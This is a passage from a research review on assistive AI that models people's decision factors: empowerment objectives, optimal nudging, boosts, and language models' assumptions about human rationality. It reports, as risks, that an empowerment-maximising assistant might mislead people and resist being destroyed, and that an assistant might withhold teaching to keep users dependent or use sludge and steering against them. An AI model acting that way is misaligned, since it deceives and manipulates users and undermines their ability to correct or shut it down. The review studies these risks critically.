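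| Navigating by text clues | Which object the text named | Clues not chosen for the person | Goal reached sooner (p < 0.01) | Assistance always last |
| Lunar Lander | The angle of a tilt indicator | The true angle | Less tilt (p < 0.05) | Assistance always last |

In the digit task, the assistant's choice of rows did far better than showing the rows from top to bottom, but only 2.5 percentage points better than showing them in random order. Most of the benefit over the top-to-bottom order therefore came from seeing different parts of the digit early.

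In the navigation task, participants had a map with some objects deliberately left out. An assistant that assumed people knew every object kept naming distinctive objects that were missing from the map. An assistant that learned from earlier rounds named distinctive objects that were on the map, and participants rated its guidance as more helpful than the unassisted clues.

In the last two tasks, the assistant had to learn from data collected in unassisted rounds, so the assisted rounds came later and practice may explain part of the improvement. The researchers think practice explains little of it, because performance was roughly constant across the unassisted rounds and improved sharply when the assistance began.

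For the lander, they blended the craft into the background so that players had to rely on a separate tilt indicator. Players behaved as though the tilt were smaller than the indicator showed, so the assistant rotated the indicator beyond the true angle. It exaggerated by different amounts for different players. (Whether an assistant may show people a false reading is a separate ethical question.)

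The exaggerated tilt reading helped players keep the lander level, but perhaps by making the tilt seem more urgent rather than by making their beliefs more accurate. The researchers assumed that a player who knew the tilt would always fire the thruster that corrects it. Under that assumption, a player who notices a small tilt but doesn't bother to correct it is indistinguishable from one who misreads it.

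*Assisted Perception* acknowledges that nobody measured the real participants' beliefs. The researchers could measure beliefs in a simulation of a person finding her way around a house. There, the typical probability she gave to her true position rose from 18% to 49%, and her success rate rose from 73% to 100%.

### Increasing the person's influence

Another approach leaves both the goal and the factors out of the model and tries to give the person more influence over what happens. Its usual measure, empowerment, comes from work by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005:

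E(s) = max I(a₁ … a_T ; s_T | s)

I is the mutual information between the person's next T actions and the state they lead to, and the maximum is over all the ways she could choose those actions. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states she can reach in T actions.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin et al., 2020) illustrates the idea with a robot that operates four doors. Door A is too narrow for the person, B leads to one place, and C and D both lead to another. If she can only stay where she is when the doors are shut, her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Opening B and C gives her three possible outcomes, which raises her empowerment to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Opening A and D as well doesn't raise it further.

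Their assistant maximises

R_original + c E_person

where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight on the person's empowerment. In one simulation, four heavy blocks surround a person in the middle of a grid, and the assistant can move them. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with others that inferred which square the person wanted to reach.

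| Assistant | Goal reached | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers it from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers it from all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the square the person wanted to reach. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new evidence about her goal, so it left the block there. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure, but the person took nearly twice as long with it as with accurate goal inference.

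Du and colleagues also ran a Lunar Lander study with 20 people and two versions of a copilot that could override the player. One version received a bonus based on the spread of the lander's final positions in ten random simulations, a substitute for empowerment, which would have taken too long to calculate during play. Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with this version and 17% with the other (p < 0.0001). The help was not entirely goal-free, because both copilots were rewarded during training for landing in the right place, although neither could see where that was. When the bonus had too much weight, the copilot tended to hover and stop the player from landing at all.

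Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use what they call effective empowerment:

𝓔 = 𝔼[Σ_t γᵗ I(a_t ; s⁺ | s_t)]

Here a_t is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is the state at a random later moment. Unlike in the older measure, the information depends on how the person actually acts, not on the most informative way she could act.

Suppose the commuter reaches a fork where two roads lead to different places. The older measure gives her 1 bit of empowerment whatever she does. If she takes the old road 90% of the time, her effective empowerment is 0.47 bits. Her habit lowers effective empowerment, but a preference for the old road would lower it by the same amount, so the measure doesn't distinguish the two. An assistant could in principle raise it by getting her to alternate between the roads, which wouldn't help her if she liked one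 better.

Myers and colleagues prove a link between this measure and reward. If the person follows the choice rule with precision β and the assistant looks far enough ahead, her average reward J satisfies

J ≥ (e/β) √𝓔

The average is over a wide range of possible goals, spread evenly across all states, and the proof requires that every state can be reached. The proof does not guarantee a good result for a particular person's goal.

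They tested the method only on simulated people. In grids with five or more blocks, it earned higher rewards than Du and colleagues' method, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. It also scored highest when paired with a simulated cook in three layouts of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In the most cramped kitchen, it scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 for the random assistant and 39.2 for an assistant that inferred the cook's reward function. The assistant that inferred the reward function failed to beat the random one in two of the three kitchens, so these results are weak evidence against goal inference in general.

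### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Real people have since tried a language model trained on this principle. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, reasoned that a programmer has little influence while typing code that anyone could have predicted. Their assistant learns to complete such code and to stop where a real choice begins. The training examples contain the longest continuation for which

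−log₂ π̂(next i tokens | code so far) < η

Tokens are words or fragments of words, π̂ is a language model's estimate of their probability, and η is a threshold. With η = 4, as in the study with people, the whole continuation must have a probability above 1/16. If the next four tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the running products are 0.9, 0.72, 0.36 and 0.036, so the suggestion ends after the third token.

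Eighteen people worked on a programming problem with this assistant and with an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which, and the order was random. Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the trained assistant more (p = 0.015). They accepted 8.08% of its suggestions and 6.18% of the untrained model's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from the trained assistant. The difference in how relevant they found the suggestions was not statistically significant.

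The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and they were roughly half as long. People may simply have liked being interrupted less. In separate tests with simulated programmers, Ellis and colleagues compared it with models trained to give short completions, and it also led to more correct programs.

However, predictable code is not always good. A programmer's habitual mistakes are easy to predict, so an assistant trained in this way may make them for her. Code can also be hard to predict but unimportant, such as a variable name that makes no difference to the program. Mathematically, the unpredictability of the next token sets only an upper limit on how much that token influences the rest.

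Preference is also a doubtful measure of whether an assistant has increased someone's influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI assistants and found that people gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them.

### Objections to empowerment

*Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024) argues that goal-free assistance typically performs worse than methods that infer the goal, because the assistant doesn't directly help the person reach the goal. Du and colleagues' grid results support this when the list of candidate goals is short and correct.

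An assistant that infers goals can be slow to adapt when people change their minds. *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems* (2024) shows that a common form of goal inference accumulates evidence for each goal without limit. If each move shifts the log-odds between two goals by one unit, someone who has made 40 moves towards the first must make 40 towards the second before the assistant considers them equally likely again. An assistant that holds no beliefs about the goal doesn't have this delay.

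A more basic objection is that people often want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and can then travel to fewer places on holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's options might discourage them from having the child. The hovering lander is a simpler case of the same problem, since landing ends the game and leaves the player with no more choices.

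Empowerment also ignores how well people can use their options. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that takes this into account while remaining neutral about the goal:

power = log₂ Σ_g C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the chance, discounted for delay, that the person would achieve goal g if she wanted it. The exponent ζ is greater than one, so a few goals that she can reach reliably count for more than many that she might reach. To calculate C(g), the assistant needs a model of how she acts under each possible goal, and that model includes factors such as β.

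Suppose she chooses from a menu of k options, wants exactly one of them, and follows the choice rule with β = 2. If that option is worth 1 to her and the others are worth 0, she picks it with probability e²/(e² + k − 1). With ζ = 2, her power rises from 0.63 bits with two options to 1.09 bits with six, then falls to 0.65 bits with twenty. For the same menus, the older empowerment measure rises from 1 bit to 2.58 and then 4.32, so an assistant that maximised it would give her the longest menu possible.

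The same measure gives an assistant a reason to ask for confirmation. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, if people give the wrong command 10% of the time and delay matters little, the best policy is to ask once before doing something irreversible. They have not tested their proposal in experiments, and they point out that it creates some troubling incentives. The assistant might mislead people about each other's behaviour if that helped them coordinate, and it would probably prevent people from destroying it, because they would then permanently lose its help.

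Other people can lose influence too. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a simulated bystander in 400 small grids. An assistant that maximised the main person's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant did in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the actions available to it. An assistant that inferred the main person's goal did so in 49% to 96%. The difference was clearest when the assistant could freeze the bystander for a few steps, which the goal-inferring version often did. Giving equal weight to both people's empowerment protected the bystander better but lowered the main person's reward.

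### Factors that allow goal-free help

Whether an assistant can help without learning the goal depends partly on the factor. Most factors allow some help of this kind, but it can be less direct than advice about what to do.

| Factor | Help that needs no goal | What still depends on the goal |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about the controls | Produce the result that she expects | Which result to choose if none fits |
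| Misread or overlooked fact | Show it clearly | Which facts come first if she can take in only a few |
| Forgetting | Remind her of what she saw | Which memories are worth an interruption |
| Effort | Complete routine steps, or make options easier to compare | Which option to recommend |
| Short planning depth | Show what lies further ahead | Which path to explore |
| Habit | Warn her early that a choice is coming | Whether to discourage the habit |

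Correcting a false belief is the clearest way to help someone without learning her goal. If she otherwise chooses well, a more accurate belief cannot make her worse off on average, whatever she wants. The exception is a person with two errors that cancel out. A commuter who always leaves ten minutes late may get to work on time only because she overestimates the drive by ten minutes.

Countering a habit is riskier. Suppose an assistant removes the commuter's default of 2.2 by making her choose afresh every morning, with β = 1 as before. If the new road is better by one unit, she takes it on 73% of mornings instead of 23%, and gains an average of 0.50 units a morning. But if the old road is better by one unit, she takes the new one on 27% of mornings instead of 4%, and loses an average of 0.23. Removing the habit is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that the new road suits her better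 is above about 32%, and an assistant that knows nothing about her goal cannot estimate that chance.

An early warning may be safer than removing the default. Hardwick and colleagues found that people could override a practised key press if they had enough time. Suppose the commuter's habit and her goal-directed control normally have equal weight, and a warning well before the lights lets goal-directed control decide alone. The default then disappears, and β doubles to 2 because her own goal has all the weight instead of half. She takes the better road on 88% of mornings, whichever road that is. She gains 0.65 units a morning if the new road is better and loses 0.08 if the old one is, so the warning is worthwhile if the chance that she would prefer the new road is above 11%. This assumes that extra time helps drivers override a habit as it helps people pressing keys.

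### Whether factors stay the same across tasks

There is little evidence that a factor learned on one task will hold for the same person on another. In the 2018 lander study, each participant's assistant used a model fitted to earlier participants' unassisted rounds. Reddy and colleagues later fitted a model to each person's own unassisted rounds, and it matched the earlier model. The misjudgment therefore seems common among people new to the game, and it held across nine landing sites. But the sites were nine versions of one task, in which everyone wanted a soft landing, and the model had already been fitted to all nine.

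The tilt distortion in *Assisted Perception* differed from player to player, so an assistant would have to learn it separately for each person. *Assisted Perception* used ten unassisted rounds and five assisted ones per player, all in the same game. None of these studies measured a factor in one kind of task and then used it to help the same people in a different kind, which would be a stronger test.

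Other factors appear less stable. Eluchans and colleagues found that people seem to plan more deeply when a problem demands it, so an assistant that learned someone's planning depth from easy puzzles would probably underestimate it on hard ones.

Beliefs about controls also change with experience. Reddy and colleagues assume that these beliefs stay fixed, which they consider reasonable for someone who has practised but still finds the system unintuitive. If the cart's operator works out what button A really does and presses it to go down, an assistant with an outdated model will send her left. To reduce this risk, the assistant can keep asking her after some tasks what she was trying to do, and update θ from her answers.

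## Should an assistant change a factor or work around it?

An assistant that knows why someone chooses badly still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose the commuter wants a faster drive but keeps to the old road because comparing routes takes effort. Her assistant can adapt its advice, recommending the new road only when she is likely to follow the advice all the way. It can change the decision by showing the new road's travel time on the dashboard so she doesn't have to look it up. Or it can change the factor by teaching her a quicker way to compare routes.

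Adapted advice and a better dashboard help a driver only while the assistant is there, whereas a new skill also affects how she drives without it. Changing a factor can therefore do more good than working around it if the factor is a fault, and more harm if it isn't.

Many changes to a decision are nudges, a term that the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made popular. *A Review of Nudges* (Congiu and Moscati, 2022) quotes their definition: a nudge alters behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives, and people can easily avoid it. Moving salads next to the till counts as a nudge, unlike paying people to eat them, which changes their economic incentives.

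### Optimal nudging

Designing a nudge can take a long search, because it is often unclear beforehand what the nudge will do. Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020), in *Optimal nudging*, replace the search with a calculation. Like Skirzyński and colleagues, they treat thinking as a metalevel MDP, in which each computation is here a look at one fact. The designer can lower the cost of examining fact c by an amount λ_c, subject to

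0 ≤ λ_c ≤ cost(c) and Σ_c λ_c ≤ Z

The budget Z rules out the trivial answer of making everything free to look at. A computer then searches for the cost reductions that maximise the expected utility of the person's choice minus her cost of looking.

This requires a prediction of what she will examine. Callaway and colleagues assume that she examines a fact if the look would pay for itself were she to decide immediately afterwards. Suppose the commuter expects an unfamiliar road to save μ minutes compared with the old one, with a standard deviation of σ. Looking up its travel time is then worth

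σ φ(μ/σ) + μ Φ(μ/σ)

minutes to her, where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. She expects the new road to be two minutes slower than the old one, give or take five, so looking it up is worth 1.15 minutes. She expects a third road, along the river, to be one minute slower, give or take two, and looking that up is worth 0.40. Each search takes effort equivalent to 1.5 minutes, so she looks up neither.

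Suppose the new road would really save her four minutes, the river road would add three, and the assistant can reduce the effort of searching by one minute in total. If it applies the reduction to the river road, she still doesn't look. If it applies the reduction to the new road, she looks, switches, and gains 3.5 minutes after subtracting the remaining effort.

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on 150 people recruited online. In each round, participants chose among six gambles, whose payouts depended on which of three colours of ball a lottery machine drew. The screen hid many of the payouts, and uncovering one cost up to four points. Uncovering all of them would have cost 36 points on average, and the researchers could lower the costs by a total of six points per round. In half the rounds they calculated which costs to lower, and in the other half they took two points off the cost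 of uncovering each of three randomly chosen payouts.

Participants earned an average of 89.66 points per round with the calculated reductions and 81.55 with the random ones (p < 0.001). Of the 8.11-point difference, 7.60 points came from better choices and 0.51 from spending fewer points on looking.

*Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023) presents a fuller version of the theory, which also predicts the effects of default options, suggested alternatives and highlighted information, and tests these predictions in experiments. Participants chose among baskets that held different numbers of several prizes, each worth a stated number of points. When the screen showed six random facts about the baskets at the start, people earned 162.7 points on average. They earned 169.8 when three of the six were the most extreme values, and 174.5 when three were selected using the theory's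 model. Showing extreme values therefore gave about 60% of the improvement that the model's selection gave.

### What the designer has to know

In these experiments, points stood for everything people wanted, so the designers knew the reward function exactly. They also used the true value of every hidden fact to choose which facts to reveal. An assistant with that much knowledge could name the best option. A nudge may still be better if the person tends to refuse advice or wants to make the comparison herself.

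A nudge based on the wrong goal will draw attention to the wrong facts. If the commuter cares about fuel, a dashboard that shows only travel times may lead her to overlook a road that would use less. She still applies her own preferences to what she sees, so the dashboard may harm her less than following wrong advice would. But the experiment with default options shows that such a nudge can still do harm.

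In that experiment, the default was the basket with the most prizes in total, so the designers could pick it without knowing what each prize was worth to anyone. Cherep and colleagues estimate that labelling it as the default raised the share of people who ended up with it from 51% to 88%, and average earnings from 160.9 to 174.9 points. But people accepted the default at the start of a round just as often when another basket was better for them. A default that suits typical preferences can help people on average while misleading those who want something unusual.

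In these laboratory tasks, participants' clicks showed how they gathered information. Outside the laboratory, the designer must also infer this. Callaway and colleagues argue that even a heavily simplified model may be enough to build a helpful nudge, even if it isn't the best one.

### Lowering the burden or raising the weight of the future

Better information does little to help someone who knows what she should do but keeps putting it off. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) considers goals that take long effort with little immediate reward, such as recovering from a shoulder injury. In its framework, called behaviour-model reinforcement learning, an assistant learns from experience when to intervene on the quantities that drive a person's decisions.

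The user model is a chain of states. The last state is a recovered shoulder, and a separate state means the person has given up. At each session she either does her exercises or skips them. Exercising is a burden but may move her one step along the chain, while skipping may set her back or lead her to quit. She plans perfectly but may give later rewards very little weight.

The assistant can do nothing, lower the burden of exercise, or raise the discount factor γ, which is the weight she gives the future. It might lower the burden with a badge, a message or cash, and raise γ by asking her to imagine a future event as if it were happening now. Each effect lasts for one session. The discount factor belongs in θ because it would stay the same if she had a different goal. The unpleasantness of exercise belongs in ω because it is an outcome. Raising γ therefore changes the factor, while lowering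 the burden changes the decision.

Suppose that every session of exercise moves her one step forward and that giving up is worth nothing. With m sessions left, Nofshin and colleagues' formula for the value of carrying on becomes

V = g γᵐ − c (1 − γᵐ)/(1 − γ)

where g is the value of recovery and c is the burden of a session. She exercises if V is above zero.

Their two example people both have γ = 0.1, so each session of delay divides the value of a reward by ten. One has a burden of 2 and the other a burden of 0.3. In the table, g is 10 and the assistant can lower the burden by 0.3 or raise γ to 0.4. These three values are illustrative, but they reproduce the pattern of interventions that Nofshin and colleagues report.

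| Sessions left | What gets the person with the heavy burden to exercise | What gets the person with the light burden to exercise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Neither intervention | Lower burden |
| 4 | Neither intervention | Lower burden |
| 3 | Neither intervention | Either intervention |
| 2 | Neither intervention | Either intervention |
| 1 | More weight on the future | No help needed |

With one session left, the person with the heavy burden values carrying on at 10 × 0.1 − 2 = −1. Lowering the burden brings this only to −0.7, but raising γ brings it to 2. With two sessions left, the value is −1.2 even with the higher γ. An assistant with only these two tools can't get her through the early sessions, but it can help the other person from the beginning.

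### When a simple user model is good enough

The assistant earns a reward when the person reaches the goal and receives a penalty if she gives up. It also receives a penalty for each intervention, so it may wait if she is still far from the goal and would need help many times. Nofshin and colleagues prove that its best policy for anyone on a chain divides the path into at most three stretches. Early on, help doesn't work or isn't worth the penalty. Then comes a stretch where she keeps going only if the assistant helps, and after that she continues without help.

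They call two user models equivalent if the assistant's best policy is the same for both, even if the two people would behave differently. Any user model that leads to a policy with these three stretches has an equivalent chain. This includes models of people whose motivation grows as they approach the goal and of people who may quit abruptly for any of several reasons. It also includes some models where progress has several dimensions, such as strength and range of movement, if these reduce to one distance from the goal.

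The chain can therefore be wrong about a person and still lead to the right help. But whether two people need the same help depends on what the assistant can do. If it could also use a third kind of intervention, they might need different help.

The tests used 200 simulated people per condition and excluded those who couldn't reach the goal even with help from an assistant that had full knowledge. When the people followed the chain model, an assistant that used it adapted faster than any alternative and matched an assistant that knew their parameters from the start. A method that learned without a user model needed hundreds of attempts to do better than chance. The next table shows the assistant's average reward on the sixth attempt when the people departed from the chain model (higher is better).

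| How the simulated people differed | Small difference: chain model | Small difference: best alternative | Large difference: chain model | Large difference: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the future varied randomly | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| They made random errors | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
| Burden varied randomly | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| Assistant mismeasured their distance from the goal | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

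The chain model did best in nine of twelve conditions when the differences were small, but its advantage often disappeared when they were large. Nofshin and colleagues haven't checked the model against real people. It also leaves out habituation, the well-documented tendency of repeated interventions to lose their effect.

The assistant is given the goal throughout. Its reward depends on whether the person recovers, whether she quits, and how often it intervenes, but not on how unpleasant she finds the exercises. The assistant would therefore push her towards recovery even if the exercises hurt more than recovery was worth to her. Nofshin and colleagues say that such an assistant should serve only people who already have a long-term goal, and must not change that goal.

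### Which factors deserve respect

Having a goal doesn't commit someone to pursuing it no matter what she must give up. Nofshin and colleagues call decision parameters "maladapted" when a person's best plan under them never reaches her stated goal. But a low discount factor γ could reflect either a failure to picture the future or a considered view about how much the future matters. In the second case, an assistant that raises γ changes what she wants from her life, even though γ counts as reward-independent.

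Retirement saving raises the same problem. *Nudges for people who think* (Szollosi, Wang-Ly and Newell, 2025) describes a hypothetical designer who believes that people should save enough to support themselves in old age. Someone may save little because she doesn't know her options, but she may also have reasons that don't come from a lack of knowledge, such as intending to keep working or thinking that she should enjoy life while she can.

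Habit and effort are similar. Suppose the new road would save the commuter four minutes, but on the old road she can drive without thinking and plan her day, which she values at five minutes of travel time. An assistant that counts only travel time will record a four-minute mistake every morning and try to correct it. If it succeeds, she loses the equivalent of a minute a day. Goldin and Reck's question about defaults, whether the burden of switching is real, also applies to routines, and an assistant can't answer it from her choices alone.

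She may also have no settled preference between the roads. Sher, McKenzie and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Choice in Context*, point out that if someone's values don't rank every pair of options, that person can choose differently in different contexts without either choice being wrong. They also question the assumption that context carries no information. A driver who sees one route highlighted may reasonably take this as a recommendation, so following it isn't necessarily a bias.

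False beliefs are the easiest case, because few people want to be wrong about, for example, which road is faster. For effort, habit and patience, the assistant could describe the pattern to the user and ask whether she would like to change it. Her answer may be an unreliable explanation of her behaviour, like the coffee drinkers' accounts of why they drank coffee, but it is better evidence of what help she would welcome.

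The commuter could also make the change herself. Reijula and Hertwig (2020) call this self-nudging, which means arranging your own surroundings to make better choices easier. She might set her navigation app to open on the new road every Monday. Reijula and Hertwig argue that this avoids worries about paternalism and manipulation, since nobody else decides what she ought to do. But it works only for factors she knows about. Some of Kool and colleagues' participants avoided the harder deck without noticing that the decks differed, so they couldn't have used self-nudging to change that habit.

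When one default must serve many people, the number who opt out is useful evidence. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, in a paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, find that choosing the default to minimise a weighted count of opt-outs is approximately optimal when the designer and the choosers agree about the value of the activity. In that case, the designer doesn't need to learn each person's goal. That condition fails if, for example, the designer thinks people undervalue saving.

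### Teaching instead of nudging

An assistant that teaches someone to decide better leaves the choice of goal to her. Hertwig and Ryall (2019), in *Nudge Versus Boost*, use the term "boost" for an intervention that gives people a lasting skill. Their example is a medical test. Suppose 5% of patients with certain symptoms have cancer, and a test gives the right answer 90% of the time whether or not they have it. Many people would assume a positive result means cancer is very likely.

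The answer is easier to see in numbers of people. Of 1,000 such patients, 50 have cancer, and 45 of them test positive. Of the 950 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So only 45 of the 140 patients who test positive, or 32%, have cancer. According to research cited by Hertwig and Ryall, people who learn this method retain it well. They can also apply it to other tests, whatever treatment they prefer.

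A boost can also work where a nudge fails. In Hertwig and Ryall's cafeteria example, a man needs a light meal on 80% of days. He trusts his instinct for choosing a cafeteria that suits his needs, but his choice of meal is right only 60% of the time. Arranging every cafeteria to favour light meals raises this to 80%, and so does teaching him how unreliable his instinct is. But if he believes he is active on most days, he orders a large meal however the cafeteria arranges its food. He is then right 20% of the time, and only teaching helps.

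However, teaching requires more effort from the person. Hertwig and Ryall assume in their model that a boost takes no effort, works instantly and lasts permanently, but they acknowledge that real boosts take time and motivation. Someone who has good reason to save effort may prefer a clear dashboard to a lesson in route planning.

Szollosi and colleagues object to nudging for a different reason. They argue that people actively try to understand their situation, and usually depart from a designer's expectations because they see the facts differently or care about different things. They reject the idea that people are "cognitive misers" who avoid thinking whenever they can, so that designers must steer them without their noticing. In their view, a nudge works by reminding people of something they already wanted, by persuading them, or by implying a threat. For example, a friendlier form won't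 change the mind of someone who understands pensions and has decided against one.

This could help explain why results vary so much. Szollosi and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of more than 200 studies that found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations. Once researchers allow for unpublished failures, the average may be close to zero, and *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) cites an estimate of 0.04. An average near zero can still include large effects in particular settings, such as the basket task, where everyone wanted points.

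Szollosi and colleagues offer a theory but no new experiment, and their theory doesn't refute the evidence that people avoid mental effort when the rewards are equal. That evidence doesn't show that people are passive, though. In Callaway and colleagues' model, people think for as long as it seems worthwhile, and in the experiments they made good use of facts that the designers had made easier to get. Both views imply that an assistant should find out what someone believes and wants before it redesigns their choices.

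### Why a helper may never teach

Hertwig and Ryall also show why a helper with partly different goals might withhold a boost, even a free one. Suppose an assistant and a driver agree about the best route on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth the assistant's owner wants her to pass a particular petrol station. A nudge and a boost lead to the same choice on the other nine days, but only a nudge can send her past the petrol station on the tenth. A boost would teach her to resist the bias that the nudge relies on, so the owner could no longer use the nudge.

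They prove that if nudges always work and the two parties disagree in one kind of situation but agree in another, the helper never teaches, even if disagreement is rare. If nudges fail in the situation where the two agree, the helper may teach, provided it gains enough there and gives little enough weight to later conflicts. An assistant could therefore give good help nearly every day and still have a reason to keep someone dependent on it.

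### Exploiting the factors

A designer who wants someone to choose a particular option can use the same calculation as one who wants to help her. Callaway and colleagues also give the formula for this, which replaces her expected utility with the probability that she chooses the target option. The designer then makes the facts that favour this option easy to examine.

A display can lead someone to a bad choice even if everything it shows is true. Suppose a road saves a commuter four minutes, but its tolls and traffic lights are each as bad for her as losing three, so the road is worth −2 minutes to her overall. If the app shows only the time saved and leaves her to look up the tolls and lights, and she assumes they are average, she will take the road. A false reading can also help people. The exaggerated tilt indicator in *Assisted Perception*, for example, helped them fly level.

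Researchers measured how far such steering can go in an international competition where teams tried to make people prefer one of two options. Each of 3,521 participants made 100 choices, trying to collect as many one-cent rewards as possible. Each option carried 25 rewards, and the teams controlled only their timing. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' algorithm gave out the target option's rewards in a regular pattern and broke the pattern whenever the participant tried the other option. It placed many of the other option's rewards at times when the participant was unlikely to choose it.

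People chose the target side 69.8% of the time. Those who stayed close to an even split collected 28.0 rewards on average, while the rest collected 24.6, so following the pattern was associated with fewer rewards.

Accounts of the competition differ on what worked best. The organisers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that quantitative models of choice were the most effective. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) says the winner was CATIE, a model that combines recent averages, trends, inertia and exploration. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report that their algorithm, based on a qualitative idea about the appeal of patterns, beat every other entry. If they are right, keeping accurate user models from people who would misuse them would not be enough to prevent this kind of exploitation.

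Designers can also exploit effort by making it harder to choose an option they don't want people to take, which is known as sludge. *Cognitive Framework of Nudge and Sludge* classifies helpful and obstructive changes by the same six processes, which include attention, memory and effort. An assistant that has learned that someone gives up after two screens could use this to shorten a form for her, or to keep her from cancelling by putting the cancel button on the third screen.

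### Safeguards and their limits

One safeguard is to state the assistant's aim as a formula, which Callaway and colleagues argue makes nudges more transparent and could let people control how an assistant nudges them. An inspector could then see whether the assistant maximises the person's utility or the sales of one product. But the formula contains an estimate of what the person wants, and that estimate can be wrong even if the assistant is open about its aim.

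Thaler and Sunstein rely mainly on easy opt-outs to protect people. But the factors that make a nudge effective also make people less likely to opt out of it. If the commuter would be better off by one unit without a nudge, but the default favors leaving it on with strength 2.2, she opts out only 23% of the time. Hertwig and Ryall add that some nudges work only because people don't notice them, and people can't opt out of a nudge they haven't noticed. They also doubt that elections will reliably remove bad designers, since voters have the same biases.

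Another proposed rule is that designers should use only methods they would be willing to defend in public. An assistant can tell the commuter that it has put the new road's travel time on her dashboard, and the display will still save her from looking it up. A player who learned that the tilt indicator exaggerates might correct for it, and the indicator would then no longer help.

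## Do current AI assistants account for these factors?

People increasingly ask chatbots for the kind of help that the commuter needs. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, and its designers don't normally give it an explicit θ. Its assumptions about how people decide come from its training, so researchers have to test it to learn what they are. Results so far suggest that these assumptions are often wrong.

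### What language models expect of people

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 on two tasks from psychology. In the first, the models predicted which of two gambles people would choose, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. The researchers compared these predictions with real choices on 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people, and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value (average payoff). The table gives the correlations when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

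| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| People | | 0.48 |

When GPT-4-Turbo answered without reasoning, its predictions correlated at 0.60 with people's choices and at 0.41 with the expected-value rule. Reasoning therefore made it much better at finding the rational choice but barely better at predicting what people choose. When Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

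However, expected value is a narrow standard of rationality. Someone who takes the certain $5 may dislike risk, and that dislike could belong in ω. The experiment shows that the models mispredict people, but it doesn't show when people are making a mistake by not maximizing expected value.

In the second task, the models saw 47 decisions in which someone chose between groups of sweets, and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the person liked one particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others together suggests a stronger liking than choosing it over one. With reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings and at 0.95 with that of a Bayesian model that assumes the chooser is rational apart from random error.

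The agreement with people is not strong evidence of accuracy, because people also overestimate how rational others are. The experiment did not compare either ranking with what the chooser liked. A chatbot that overestimates people's rationality when interpreting their choices would make the same mistake as the goal-only assistant.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training text may be part of the cause, since editors remove mistakes and fallacies from books and articles. They propose one model that behaves as people expect and another that behaves as people actually do. An assistant needs the second kind to predict whether someone will follow its advice.

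The closest studies of newer models measure the models' own choices, not their predictions of people's choices. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people the same gambles. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an expected-value maximiser, but at no more than 0.42 with people's. The gambles were variations on only three pairs, which probably led people to depart from expected value more than most gambles would. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that models that reason before answering maximise expected gains by default.

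These results don't show whether models from 2026 predict people better than models from 2024 did, because a model can choose rationally and still predict that people won't. None of these studies documents a deployed assistant that infers reward-independent factors from its user's behaviour. A chatbot may retain from earlier conversations that the commuter drives to work and hates tolls, but to estimate θ it would also have to infer why she ignored its last three suggestions. Researchers have built systems that do this kind of inference, such as the vocabulary tutor that estimated how fast each learner forgot, but they are prototypes for narrow tasks.

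### Learning the user model from people

A designer can train the user model on records of what people do instead of specifying the factors. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) tried this in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the player sees a blueprint of the house to be built, but the assistant can watch the player and add or remove blocks. A correct change by either of them earns one point, and a wrong change loses one. The 1,100 grid positions and ten block types allow more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

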